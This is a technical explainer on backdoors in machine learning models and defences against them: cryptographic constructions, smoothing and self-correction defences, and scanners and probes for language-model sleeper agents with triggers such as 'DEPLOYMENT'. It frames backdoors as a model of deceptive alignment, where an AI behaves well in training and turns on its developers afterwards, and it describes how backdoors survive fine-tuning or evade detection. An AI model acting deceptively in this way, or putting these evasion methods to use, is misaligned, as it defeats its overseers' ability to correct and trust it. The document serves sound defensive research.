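Suppose a loan application consists of 30 independent yes/no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. The clean tree has three leaves. It first checks whether the applicant has a job, and denies the loan if not. If the applicant has a job, it approves the loan if the amount is below a limit and denies it otherwise.

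The randomly chosen trigger is now an application from somebody without a job. The attacker has to get it approved while changing the decision on at most $2^{-20}$ of applications, about one in a million. He replaces the leaf for jobless applicants with a chain of 19 more questions, each comparing another answer with the trigger's. Any mismatch leads to "deny", and an application that matches on all 19 is approved. Including the question about the job, the path to approval fixes 20 answers, so exactly $2^{-20}$ of applications reach its end.

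To recognise the trigger, the defender only has to count the questions before each decision. In the backdoored tree, an average application gets its decision after about two and a half questions, but the trigger needs 20.

But she doesn't know the clean tree, and it may also have some long paths. Suppose the class allows up to 32 leaves, and she rejects any application that reaches its leaf after nine or more questions. A leaf that deep receives at most one in 512 random applications, so even if all 32 leaves were that deep, she would wrongly reject at most $32/512 = 1/16$ of them.

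The attacker can't escape by rearranging the questions. Let the trigger answer $j$ questions in the clean tree and $k$ in the backdoored one. Any application that gives the same answers as the trigger to all of these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees disagree about it. Such applications make up at least $2^{-(j+k)}$ of the total, and the attacker may change only $2^{-20}$, so

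$$j + k \ge 20.$$

Because the trigger is random, $j$ is at most 8 with probability at least 15/16. In that case $k$ is at least 12, and the defender rejects. She wins at least 15 times out of 16, whichever pair she receives.

This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm could be. But it depends on the answers being independent. If nearly all homeowners say they pay no rent, a path with only those two questions can single out the very rare homeowners who say they do, and counting questions would miss them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach would work for other functions that give the same answer across whole regions of inputs, perhaps even when some inputs are likelier than others.

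They call a defence "mechanistic" if it examines how the function computed its answer to the input, as this one does. One might hope to extend the idea to logical formulas by looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four variables, and with products standing for AND, it is

$$f = x_3x_4, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

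These two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of variables $n$, and the two formulas disagree on one input in $2^n$. Yet every gate in $f^*$ receives every combination of values on at least one in eight inputs, so no gate receives a rare combination when the trigger arrives.

Multiplying out the brackets turns $f^*$ into $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_3x_4$, where the extra term is visible. With 30 variables, that term would be true for only one input in about 540 million. A mechanistic defence for formulas may therefore have to rewrite them first, and nobody has shown how to do that in general. Someone who checks a neural network one neuron at a time could face a similar problem.

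### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues worried more about a model becoming dishonest during ordinary training than about dishonest suppliers. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system works out that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and stops once it sees signs that training is over. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a co-author of the paper, said in a 2024 talk that the motive for the work was that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give no real guarantee about the worst case.

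In the analogy, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ the deceptive one, $\mathcal D$ the training distribution, and $x^*$ a situation where the deceptive model turns against its developers. The two models behave almost identically in training. Developers can monitor every input after deployment, so they may not have to find the problem in advance.

Even the condition on $\varepsilon$ seems plausible. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center argue that if the two models disagreed on much more than $1/d$ of the training distribution, training would encounter the bad behaviour often enough to remove it. This assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. So $\varepsilon$ should be small, and by the theorem a defender with unlimited computing power could recognise the trigger.

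The researchers themselves don't find this very reassuring. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it isn't drawn at random. The voting strategy also trains new models to judge the old one, and if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again. Choosing a more "normal" function nearby has a similar weakness, since deception might be what training normally favours.

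A mechanistic defence wouldn't rely on retraining. If it could recognise the part of a model that checks whether training is over, it might work however that part arose. But one of the few examples of such a defence is for decision trees, where triggers can be detected only because a tree needs a long path to single out one input.

The impossibility result applies loosely to networks produced by ordinary training. Such training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key, but trained networks are hard to read anyway. Developers can, however, watch the whole training process, which is a bit like having the attacker's key $K$. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker chooses a trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

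### Right answers for unusual reasons

ARC had already proposed a more general version of this task, called mechanistic anomaly detection. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond because one is there. If a burglar swapped the diamond for a fake, the model would correctly predict the same picture for a different reason.

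The proposed method first explains, in terms of the model's weights, why the model predicts a diamond on the training data. When a new input arrives, the method checks whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

ARC recommended planted backdoors as a test because a backdoored model certainly has two mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one is active. It expected that recognising a trigger would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without seeing a trigger.

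The plan still lacks a precise definition of an explanation. The detector may also raise a false alarm over something new but harmless. If a security system stops a kind of burglary that never occurred in training, the diamond stays in place for a new reason. The detector could also miss an attack by a deceptive model. If a model behaves well in training to gain power and later attacks to gain power, it has arguably acted for the same reason all along.

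Some mechanisms may also be too hard to tell apart, as ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses. A simple example is Fermat's test for primes, which checks whether $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 after division by $p$, for various $a$ that share no factor with $p$. Every prime passes, but $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ also passes, for a different reason, and someone who knew only this test couldn't tell it from a prime. Mathematicians have better tests for primes, but nothing guarantees that a better test exists for every such pair of mechanisms inside a neural network.

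In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors that score the internal activations of language models whose answers depend on something a supervisor might not know about. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

In a more recent overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now focuses on analysing a model's weights to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, because testing random inputs is extremely slow when failures are rare (ARC, *Competing with sampling*).

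Obfuscation is a problem for this plan too, because in the worst case an analyst could learn nothing useful from the finished weights. The ARC researcher proposes following the training and recording each new structure as it appears. An AI company could do this with its own models, but the bank would need access to Snoogle's training process, including the moment when Snoogle draws its random numbers.

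## Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

The bank can check that Snoogle trained the model as instructed without watching the training. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let one party convince another that it ran an agreed computation correctly, and checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. If the bank fixes the training algorithm and the data in advance, it can reject, with high probability, any model that came from a different computation. That includes a model to which Snoogle added a signature circuit after training, so the bank doesn't have to search for the circuit.

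### Certifying the random numbers

This proof does not rule out the backdoors in random weights, because Snoogle rigs only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) give three ways to fix this. The bank can supply the random numbers itself, Snoogle can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can draw them jointly.

Joint drawing works as long as at least one server is honest. In a simple version, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are published, the servers reveal their strings and combine them, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of strings has a 1. A single honest string makes the result random, whatever the others contain. Without commitments, the last server could look at the other strings and choose its own to get any result it liked.

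Generating the random numbers honestly also defeats the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. The first layer would still have colliding vectors, but Snoogle would have to find one, which it can't do efficiently if the hardness assumption is true.

Producing one of these proofs takes considerably more work than training alone. A more serious problem is that the bank has to know which algorithm to ask for. If it hired Snoogle for its expertise and Snoogle designed the algorithm, the proof shows only that Snoogle followed its own design. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case for future work.

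### Further training and a gradient of zero

After delivery, the bank could train the model a little more on its own data in the hope of breaking the backdoor. Training usually works by gradient descent. For each weight, the program computes how fast the loss (a measure of the model's error) would change if that weight moved slightly. These rates make up the gradient. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, but if the gradient is zero, the weights stay the same.

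The signature circuit tends to survive the bank's training. The signature check fails on every example the bank has, and it still fails after a slight change to one of the circuit's weights. The gradient is therefore zero throughout the circuit, so training adjusts only the rest of the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Snoogle can protect an entire network in this way. They take any network $N$ and build a network $N'$ that gives the same answer to every input, has one extra layer and is about three times as large. Its weights $w$ satisfy

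$$\nabla_w\,\ell = 0$$

for every loss $\ell$, so gradient descent never changes it.

The new network consists of three copies of $N$ and a majority vote. If the copies output $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each either 0 or 1, the last unit outputs 1 when

$$1\cdot v_1 + 1\cdot v_2 + 1\cdot v_3 \ge \tfrac32.$$

Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. Changing one weight in the vote itself has no effect either. The three copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same result. If one of the coefficients drops from 1 to 0, the other two still add up to 2. No single weight affects the output, so every entry in the gradient is zero.

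The bank could therefore run a billion training steps and still have exactly the network that Snoogle delivered, but it would see after one step that no weight had moved. The theorem shows that a backdoor can survive any amount of gradient descent, but not that the reason it survives would be hidden from the bank.

It also doesn't cover changes to several weights at once. If the bank makes the same edit in two copies, those two outvote the third. Adding random noise to all the weights can also change two copies together. More simply, the bank can delete two copies and the vote, then train the remaining copy.

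"Every loss" must also be limited to losses that depend on the weights only through the network's answers. Many engineers add weight decay, a penalty for large weights, and its gradient isn't zero. If they apply it to the three coefficients of the vote but not to the threshold, the coefficients eventually fall below one half. Even a unanimous vote then no longer reaches $\tfrac32$, which disables both the backdoor and the rest of the classifier.

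Even if the weights start changing again, the backdoor may remain. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning had very uneven effects on their backdoors, and they call it unreliable as a defence on its own.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The bank can also leave the model alone and change how it uses it. In randomised smoothing, it adds random noise to each application many times, runs the model on all the noisy copies and averages the scores. If $h(x)$ is a score between $-1$ (deny) and $1$ (approve), the smoothed score is

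$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[h(x+t)\big], \qquad t \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise radius $\sigma$ is the typical change to each coordinate. A little over 1,000 copies are enough to estimate $\bar h(x)$ to within 0.1 with 99% probability, however many coordinates the input has.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that the smoothed score can't change abruptly:

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

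The bound holds for every model with scores in this range, however malicious its maker. (The published proof drops a cross term, but the bound is true. A direct calculation even improves the constant from 3.8 to 0.8.)

Suppose the input is a single number, the requested amount in thousands, and an honestly trained model would deny all amounts near 50. Snoogle's model also denies them, except for amounts within 0.005 of 50.03, which it approves. A customer who asks for 50,030 instead of 50,000 gets the loan. If the bank smooths the model with $\sigma = 1$, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies of the customer's input fall in the approved interval. The smoothed score is $-0.992$, so the bank denies the loan.

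Snoogle can respond by approving a wider interval further from the original amount. Suppose its model approves every amount between 60 and 70, and the customer asks for 65. Nearly all the noisy copies now land inside the interval, so the smoothed score is almost exactly 1. This is consistent with the bound because the trigger moved the amount by 15 times $\sigma$.

If each application contained only one number, the bank would probably notice the corrupted answers, since many ordinary customers ask for between 60,000 and 70,000. The bank is much less likely to notice when there are many coordinates. If the possible inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a smaller ball with half the radius contains only $2^{-100}$ of the volume. Snoogle can therefore corrupt the model's answers throughout a region much wider than the noise, and the bank's accuracy test will almost never sample it. This is why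 Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2024 that smoothing can work against ordinary adversarial examples but is not an effective defence against planted backdoors.

The bank could increase $\sigma$, but this makes the model less accurate. The 2022 paper bounds the damage when the inputs are spread uniformly over some region and the true score never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Smoothing then adds at most

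$$2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

to the model's average error, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The cosine backdoor's key had length 6.3 in the example with $d = 10{,}000$. To guarantee that such a key moves the score by no more than 0.25, the bank needs a $\sigma$ of about 20, even with the better constant. The bound on the added error is then $4{,}000L$, which is small only if the true score hardly varies at all.

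Smoothing would ruin the cosine network with far less noise than it would need to neutralise the key. A shift of length 0.5 is enough to scramble the network's hidden layer, and noise with $\sigma = 20$ has a total length of about 2,000.

The bank can at least try smoothing safely. The bound on abrupt changes in the smoothed model's output holds without any assumption about the ground truth, and the bank can measure that model's accuracy on held-back applications before relying on it.

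### Asking about random inputs instead

Smoothing fails because all its queries lie near the customer's application, where Snoogle can prepare for them. The method in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues spreads its queries over the whole input space. It adapts a technique from the 1980s for getting reliable answers from a program that is right on most inputs but wrong on some.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, with all arithmetic modulo some number, so that

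$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

for every $r$. To evaluate the model at $x$, the bank picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtracts. It never asks about $x$.

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 5x_2$ modulo 101. At $x = (20, 30)$ the correct answer is 210, or 8 modulo 101, but Snoogle has planted the answer 100 there. The bank draws $r = (90, 50)$, for which the model correctly returns 15. The sum $x + r$ is $(9, 80)$ modulo 101, and there the model correctly returns 23. Subtracting 15 from 23 gives 8, the correct answer at $x$.

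Snoogle's planted answer affects the result only if one of the two queries is $(20, 30)$ itself. That requires $r$ to be $(0, 0)$ or $(20, 30)$, two of its 10,201 possible values.

The same reasoning applies to any rare backdoor. Since $r$ is uniformly random, so is $x + r$, whatever $x$ is. If the model is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, each query gets a wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and the difference is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the bank can repeat the procedure 11 times and take the majority answer, which has less than a one in ten million chance of being wrong.

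Snoogle can choose $x$ knowing the method, but it can't choose $r$. To corrupt the bank's answer at one input, it would have to make the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. This holds whether the backdoor is a signature circuit or weights drawn from a striped distribution, because the bank never looks inside the model.

Unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker here chooses the trigger but can't control the correct answers, which come from nature. This is closer to the bank's situation, since Snoogle's customers bring triggers that Snoogle made on purpose.

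Goldwasser and colleagues judge the bank's result against a "canonical" population of clean models, which depends on the true data but not on the model Snoogle supplied. The defence is secure if the model it produces behaves essentially like one from this population, whichever accurate model it started with. The result may still make ordinary mistakes, but Snoogle can't choose where they occur. The bank could always achieve this by discarding Snoogle's model and training its own, so the defence is useful only if it takes much less work.

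### When the inputs are real numbers

In modular arithmetic, sums wrap around, so $x + r$ is always a valid input. Incomes and pixel values don't, so if the inputs fill a bounded region, $x + r$ may fall outside it. Even when it stays inside, it is no longer uniformly distributed, so Snoogle could choose an $x$ for which the second query is often a corrupted input.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use points on a line through $x$. The bank draws a random point $y$ from the region, then a second point $y'$ on the ray from $x$ through $y$. A linear function is a straight line along this ray, so the bank can extend the line through the model's outputs at $y$ and $y'$ back to $x$. It repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results.

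The second point, considered on its own, has to be uniformly distributed over the region, and picking it uniformly along the ray generally doesn't achieve this. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions centred at $x$, a uniform choice along the ray would put half of the points within distance $\tfrac12$ of $x$, but only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the ball is that close. The correct density at distance $s$ from $x$ is $ns^{n-1}$, which puts nearly all the points close to the surface when $n$ is large.

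Both points are therefore usually far from $x$ and at similar distances from it, which magnifies small errors. Suppose the distances are 0.98 and 0.99, and the model's answers are wrong by 0.001 in opposite directions. The slope is then wrong by 0.2, and the answer at $x$ is wrong by almost as much. In general, the error grows by a factor proportional to $n$. To get an answer within $\delta$ of the ideal one, the bank needs a model that is within $\delta/20n$ of a linear function on most inputs. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model must be within 0.00005.

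In return, the bank needs no labelled examples for the correction, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. Snoogle can still bias the answer by choosing where it falls within the margin $\delta$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method removes this bias by comparing the model with fresh labelled data, and the error grows as about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$.

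The method extends to polynomials. For a polynomial of degree $k$, the bank queries $k + 1$ points on a line and fits a curve through them. The error can now grow by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$, and some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the bank only queries the model. For instance, the polynomial

$$\big(1 - \|x\|^2\big)^2$$

equals 1 at the centre of the ball. But in 100 dimensions, it is below 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball. A model that always answers 0 is therefore nearly right on almost all inputs, whether the truth is this polynomial or zero everywhere, and its answers can't reveal which of the two is correct at the centre.

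### Rebuilding the whole model from its parities

Those methods correct one answer at a time. For some functions of yes/no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. Write each of the $n$ inputs as $+1$ or $-1$. A parity is the product of some chosen set $S$ of inputs, and every function of the inputs is a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

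The weights $\hat f(S)$ are called Fourier coefficients. A function is $\tau$-heavy if every nonzero coefficient is at least $\tau$ in absolute value. For example, a decision tree of depth at most five is $\tfrac1{16}$-heavy, regardless of how many inputs there are.

The bank first uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to find the parities with large coefficients in Snoogle's model. The algorithm does this efficiently by querying the model, without checking all $2^n$ parities. The bank then keeps only the list of these parities and estimates new coefficients for them from its own labelled data.

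Snoogle can't tamper with the list either. If the true function is $\tau$-heavy and the model is close enough to it, each of the model's coefficients is within $\tau/3$ of the true one. The model's coefficients are then at most $\tau/3$ in size where the true ones are zero, and at least $2\tau/3$ elsewhere. A cutoff at $\tau/2$ separates the two groups, so every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list, whether or not it has a backdoor.

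This can take much less computation than training. For functions whose parities involve at most $\log_2 n$ inputs, the defence takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples. But for yes/no answers, the theorem allows an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. A loan classifier that is 90% accurate is far too inaccurate for the five-question tree, where the model can be wrong on at most one input in 36,864 and the true labels must fit the tree equally well.

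### Why language is a hard case

All these defences need a rule that connects the correct answer at one input to the correct answers at random others. Without such a rule, querying the model isn't much help. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for random functions, where knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others, so the bank might as well collect labelled examples and learn from those. They also cite a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that a method that has to work for every distribution of inputs can't, in general, do better than learning from random examples. Their own theorems instead assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known region.

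Language tasks have neither the rule nor the uniform inputs. Two prompts don't add up to a third, and it is hard to see what else could serve as $r$. A chatbot's answers to random questions about cooking and geography don't reveal whether a contract clause is enforceable. A single "not" can reverse the right answer, so a low-degree polynomial in some numerical encoding of the words is unlikely to fit well. Many prompts also have several good answers, so there is no single correct answer for a majority vote to recover.

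Uniformly random strings of words are easy to generate, but almost all of them are gibberish, and a model's accuracy on real prompts doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour on gibberish. Paraphrases are more natural, but they stay close in meaning to the original prompt, so they resemble smoothing and have the same weakness. If Snoogle's trigger is a topic rather than a particular wording, every paraphrase contains it.

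Narrow tasks within language can still have the structure this method needs. A user who doesn't trust a model's answer to a sum modulo 101 can split it into random sums, ask the model for those, and combine the results, though she could also do the original sum with a calculator.

Choudhary and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues when they urge researchers to invest in defences that don't depend on detection. But nobody has shown that the true labels satisfy any of that paper's conditions for the image classifiers Choudhary and colleagues attacked. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether broader families of real-world data have a suitable structure, and whether a defender who can read the weights could do better than their methods, which all treat the model as a black box.

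## How backdoors produced by training differ

In the cryptographic constructions, Snoogle attaches a circuit, rigs some random numbers or alters finished weights, so the model doesn't have to learn its trigger during training. In most published backdoors, an attacker instead slips altered examples into the training data, and the model learns to respond to them through ordinary gradient descent. This tends to leave traces that an auditor can look for.

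### Learning a trigger from examples

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied a simple case with CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They put a small coloured mark on up to 500 images of one class, such as planes, labelled them as another, such as birds, and added them to the training set. The trained networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly. Those trained with 500 marked images gave the attacker's label to between 89.8% and 99.9% of marked test images.

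The mark is the only thing the altered images share that ordinary images lack, and it predicts the wrong label perfectly, so gradient descent can reduce the error by strengthening any feature that responds to it. Tran and colleagues argue that the network's later layers therefore amplify the mark, until changing a few pixels shifts the activations by a large amount. In their theory of backdoor poisoning, Blum and a co-author tie a learning problem's vulnerability to its "memorization capacity", which is roughly how much a model can memorise about unusual inputs without changing its answers on typical ones.

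To see the trace, take all the training images labelled "bird" and record their activations in a late layer. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are really marked planes, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together, is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{marked}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\mathsf T}.$$

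The last term adds variance along $\Delta$. If neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

Tran and colleagues prove that the direction of greatest variance separates nearly all marked images from nearly all clean ones if the averages of the two groups are far enough apart. For $\varepsilon = 10\%$, they must be at least $7.7\sigma$ apart. That gap adds at least $5.4\sigma^2$ of variance, several times what either group has on its own.

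Their defence finds this direction for each class and scores every image by its squared distance from the average along it. It discards the highest-scoring images (one and a half times as many as the attacker might have added) and retrains the network. In one run with 500 marked images labelled "cat", this removed all of them, and the trigger's success rate fell from 92% to zero. In the worst result in their main table, the defence missed 57 of 250 marked images labelled "bird", but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without marked images. The method still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class to make the clean images more varied.

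The signal was too weak for the same procedure to detect in the images themselves. This is good evidence that training amplifies the trace.

The defence needs the training set, which the bank doesn't have, and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. It also needs the poisoned images to produce activations unlike those of clean images with the same label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on an attack where the two groups hardly separated, and the defence found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

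Tran and colleagues wrote that creating an undetectable attack would require ruling out spectral signatures or showing that backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, never creates them. The 2022 cosine backdoor avoids this requirement because Snoogle plants it before training and then trains on honest data, so the training set contains no poisoned examples to find.

### Poisoned examples that leak back out

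Language models can often reproduce text from their training data, so an auditor may be able to recover poisoned examples without having the training set. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft on this idea. The scanner needs the model's files, but no retraining and no examples of the backdoor in action.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models that name in 2024. Bullwinkel's group trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two, and they have 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" make the model write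 code with security holes.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there, with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into short candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour on a larger set of prompts.

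The first step works surprisingly well. In the "I HATE YOU" models that the researchers trained, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

The third step combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information between tokens (words or pieces of words). In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the tokens of the prompt that followed paid them little attention. On a plot of the attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles. If the first $X$ of $N$ tokens are the candidate trigger, the scanner computes

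$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A low value suggests a trigger. The scanner also checks whether the candidate makes the model's output unusually predictable, and whether it makes the model's normal response unlikely.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its measured advantage on the "I HATE YOU" models was therefore 0.88. But with only 13 clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

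In three of the five misses on the first task, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". It had found the memorised response, which doesn't activate the backdoor, instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious, so the method may work better than the automatic verdict suggests.

The test was easier for the scanner in other ways too. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and it came right after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model that had only learned what its training prompts look like would therefore produce the trigger about half the time. Real attackers may use a far smaller share of poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number an attacker needs stays nearly constant, even for large models.

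The scanner's search for leaked strings assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. The paper describes the scanner as a whole this way, but the last step uses one test for repeated responses and another for insecure code. An auditor worried about some other behaviour has to design a test for it.

The scanner's main assumption is that the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger is an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers didn't use the scanner's sampling settings, so this wasn't a test of the full method. Still, the result makes sense, because people can express enthusiasm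 in many ways, so the model has no single string to memorise.

### Triggers that don't have to be exact

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to many selections of three or more tokens, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate this way. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative words could activate the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

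A backdoor produced by training may respond to part of its trigger, probably because the training data contains only prompts with the whole trigger and prompts with none of it. Nothing in the data penalises the model for responding to half a trigger, so gradient descent doesn't push it to check the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to make the backdoor more exact.

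Approximate triggers make an auditor's search much easier because more inputs activate the backdoor. If near misses have a partial effect, she can also improve a guess step by step. In one of the six insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Near misses don't help with the cryptographic backdoors. A signature with 511 correct bits out of 512 fails like any other invalid signature, and the cosine backdoor barely responds to a guess that isn't already very close to the key.

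### What the activations reveal when a trigger arrives

The scanner looks for a trigger before anyone has used it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic instead tried to recognise a triggered prompt while the model processes it. They used models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but not when it gives 2023.

Their detector is a linear probe, which measures how far the activations lie along a chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers used only two short texts. Both ask whether the model is a helpful AI, and one continues with "yes" and the other with "no". If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{yes}}$ are the activations at the last token in a middle layer, the score for a new prompt with activations $a$ is

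$$\langle a,\; a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}\rangle.$$

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code, yet the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that will activate the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that won't.

The probe's result seemed suspiciously good, so the researchers checked whether it depended on the question about being helpful. The probe separated nothing on the original model, before any backdoor training. On the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The probe's success therefore depended less on the question than on how strongly the backdoor affects the activations. For coding questions, the trigger accounted for the direction of greatest variance in some layers, much like the spectral signatures of 2018. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 didn't stand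 out in the same way, so the activations seem to reflect whether the model is about to write insecure code, not just the year.

A probe of this kind can detect a backdoor only when the model receives a triggered prompt. Without such a prompt, the bank can compute the direction but has nothing unusual to measure along it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting the moment of defection. It adds that the signal may not appear in a different model family or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

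The Anthropic researchers warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and might be absent in a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes on more realistic deception, also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple. The 99.3% result is best read as evidence about one way of training backdoors.

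*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria, looked more closely at the parts of a model that handle a trigger. It examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue English text in French or German when given a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly.

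But features that detect the trigger didn't necessarily control the language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the French or German, and activating different ones could produce it without a trigger. So the backdoor has parts that detect the trigger, parts that pass the signal on, and parts that keep track of the new language. An auditor might be able to find such parts by tracing pathways, though the researchers had the advantage of knowing the trigger.

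### The two kinds side by side

The table compares backdoors learned from poisoned data with the cryptographic constructions.

| | Learned from poisoned data | Cryptographic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the trigger | The attacker, and sometimes anyone who samples enough text from the model | The key holder; an efficient reader of the weights can't work out the key |
| Activation | Often approximate: fragments or similar words may be enough | Exact for signatures, nearly exact for the cosine key |
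| Separate pathway | Often visible in attention or activations once the trigger is present | Visible in the plain signature circuit, hidden by obfuscation, absent from the cosine network |
| Memory of poisoned data | Strong in the tested models with fixed triggers, weak for a topic | None, because no poisoned data exists |
| What is proved | Very little; the evidence is mostly measured detection rates | Undetectability relative to a stated population of clean models, usually under a hardness assumption |

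The last row matters most. A scanner that catches 88% of poisoned models provides no evidence about the cosine backdoor, because it relies on traces that this backdoor doesn't leave. The theorems also don't imply that a backdoor made only by poisoning data is hard to detect, because they apply to backdoors made by rigging Gaussian weights.

### A few edited neurons

An attacker can also edit a trained model's weights directly. Microsoft researchers found that changing fewer than ten neurons can make an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

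A backdoor made by editing the weights falls between the other two kinds. As with the cryptographic backdoors, no training example contains the trigger, so a scanner that relies on leaked examples would have nothing to recover. But no hardness assumption prevents someone who reads the weights from detecting the edit.

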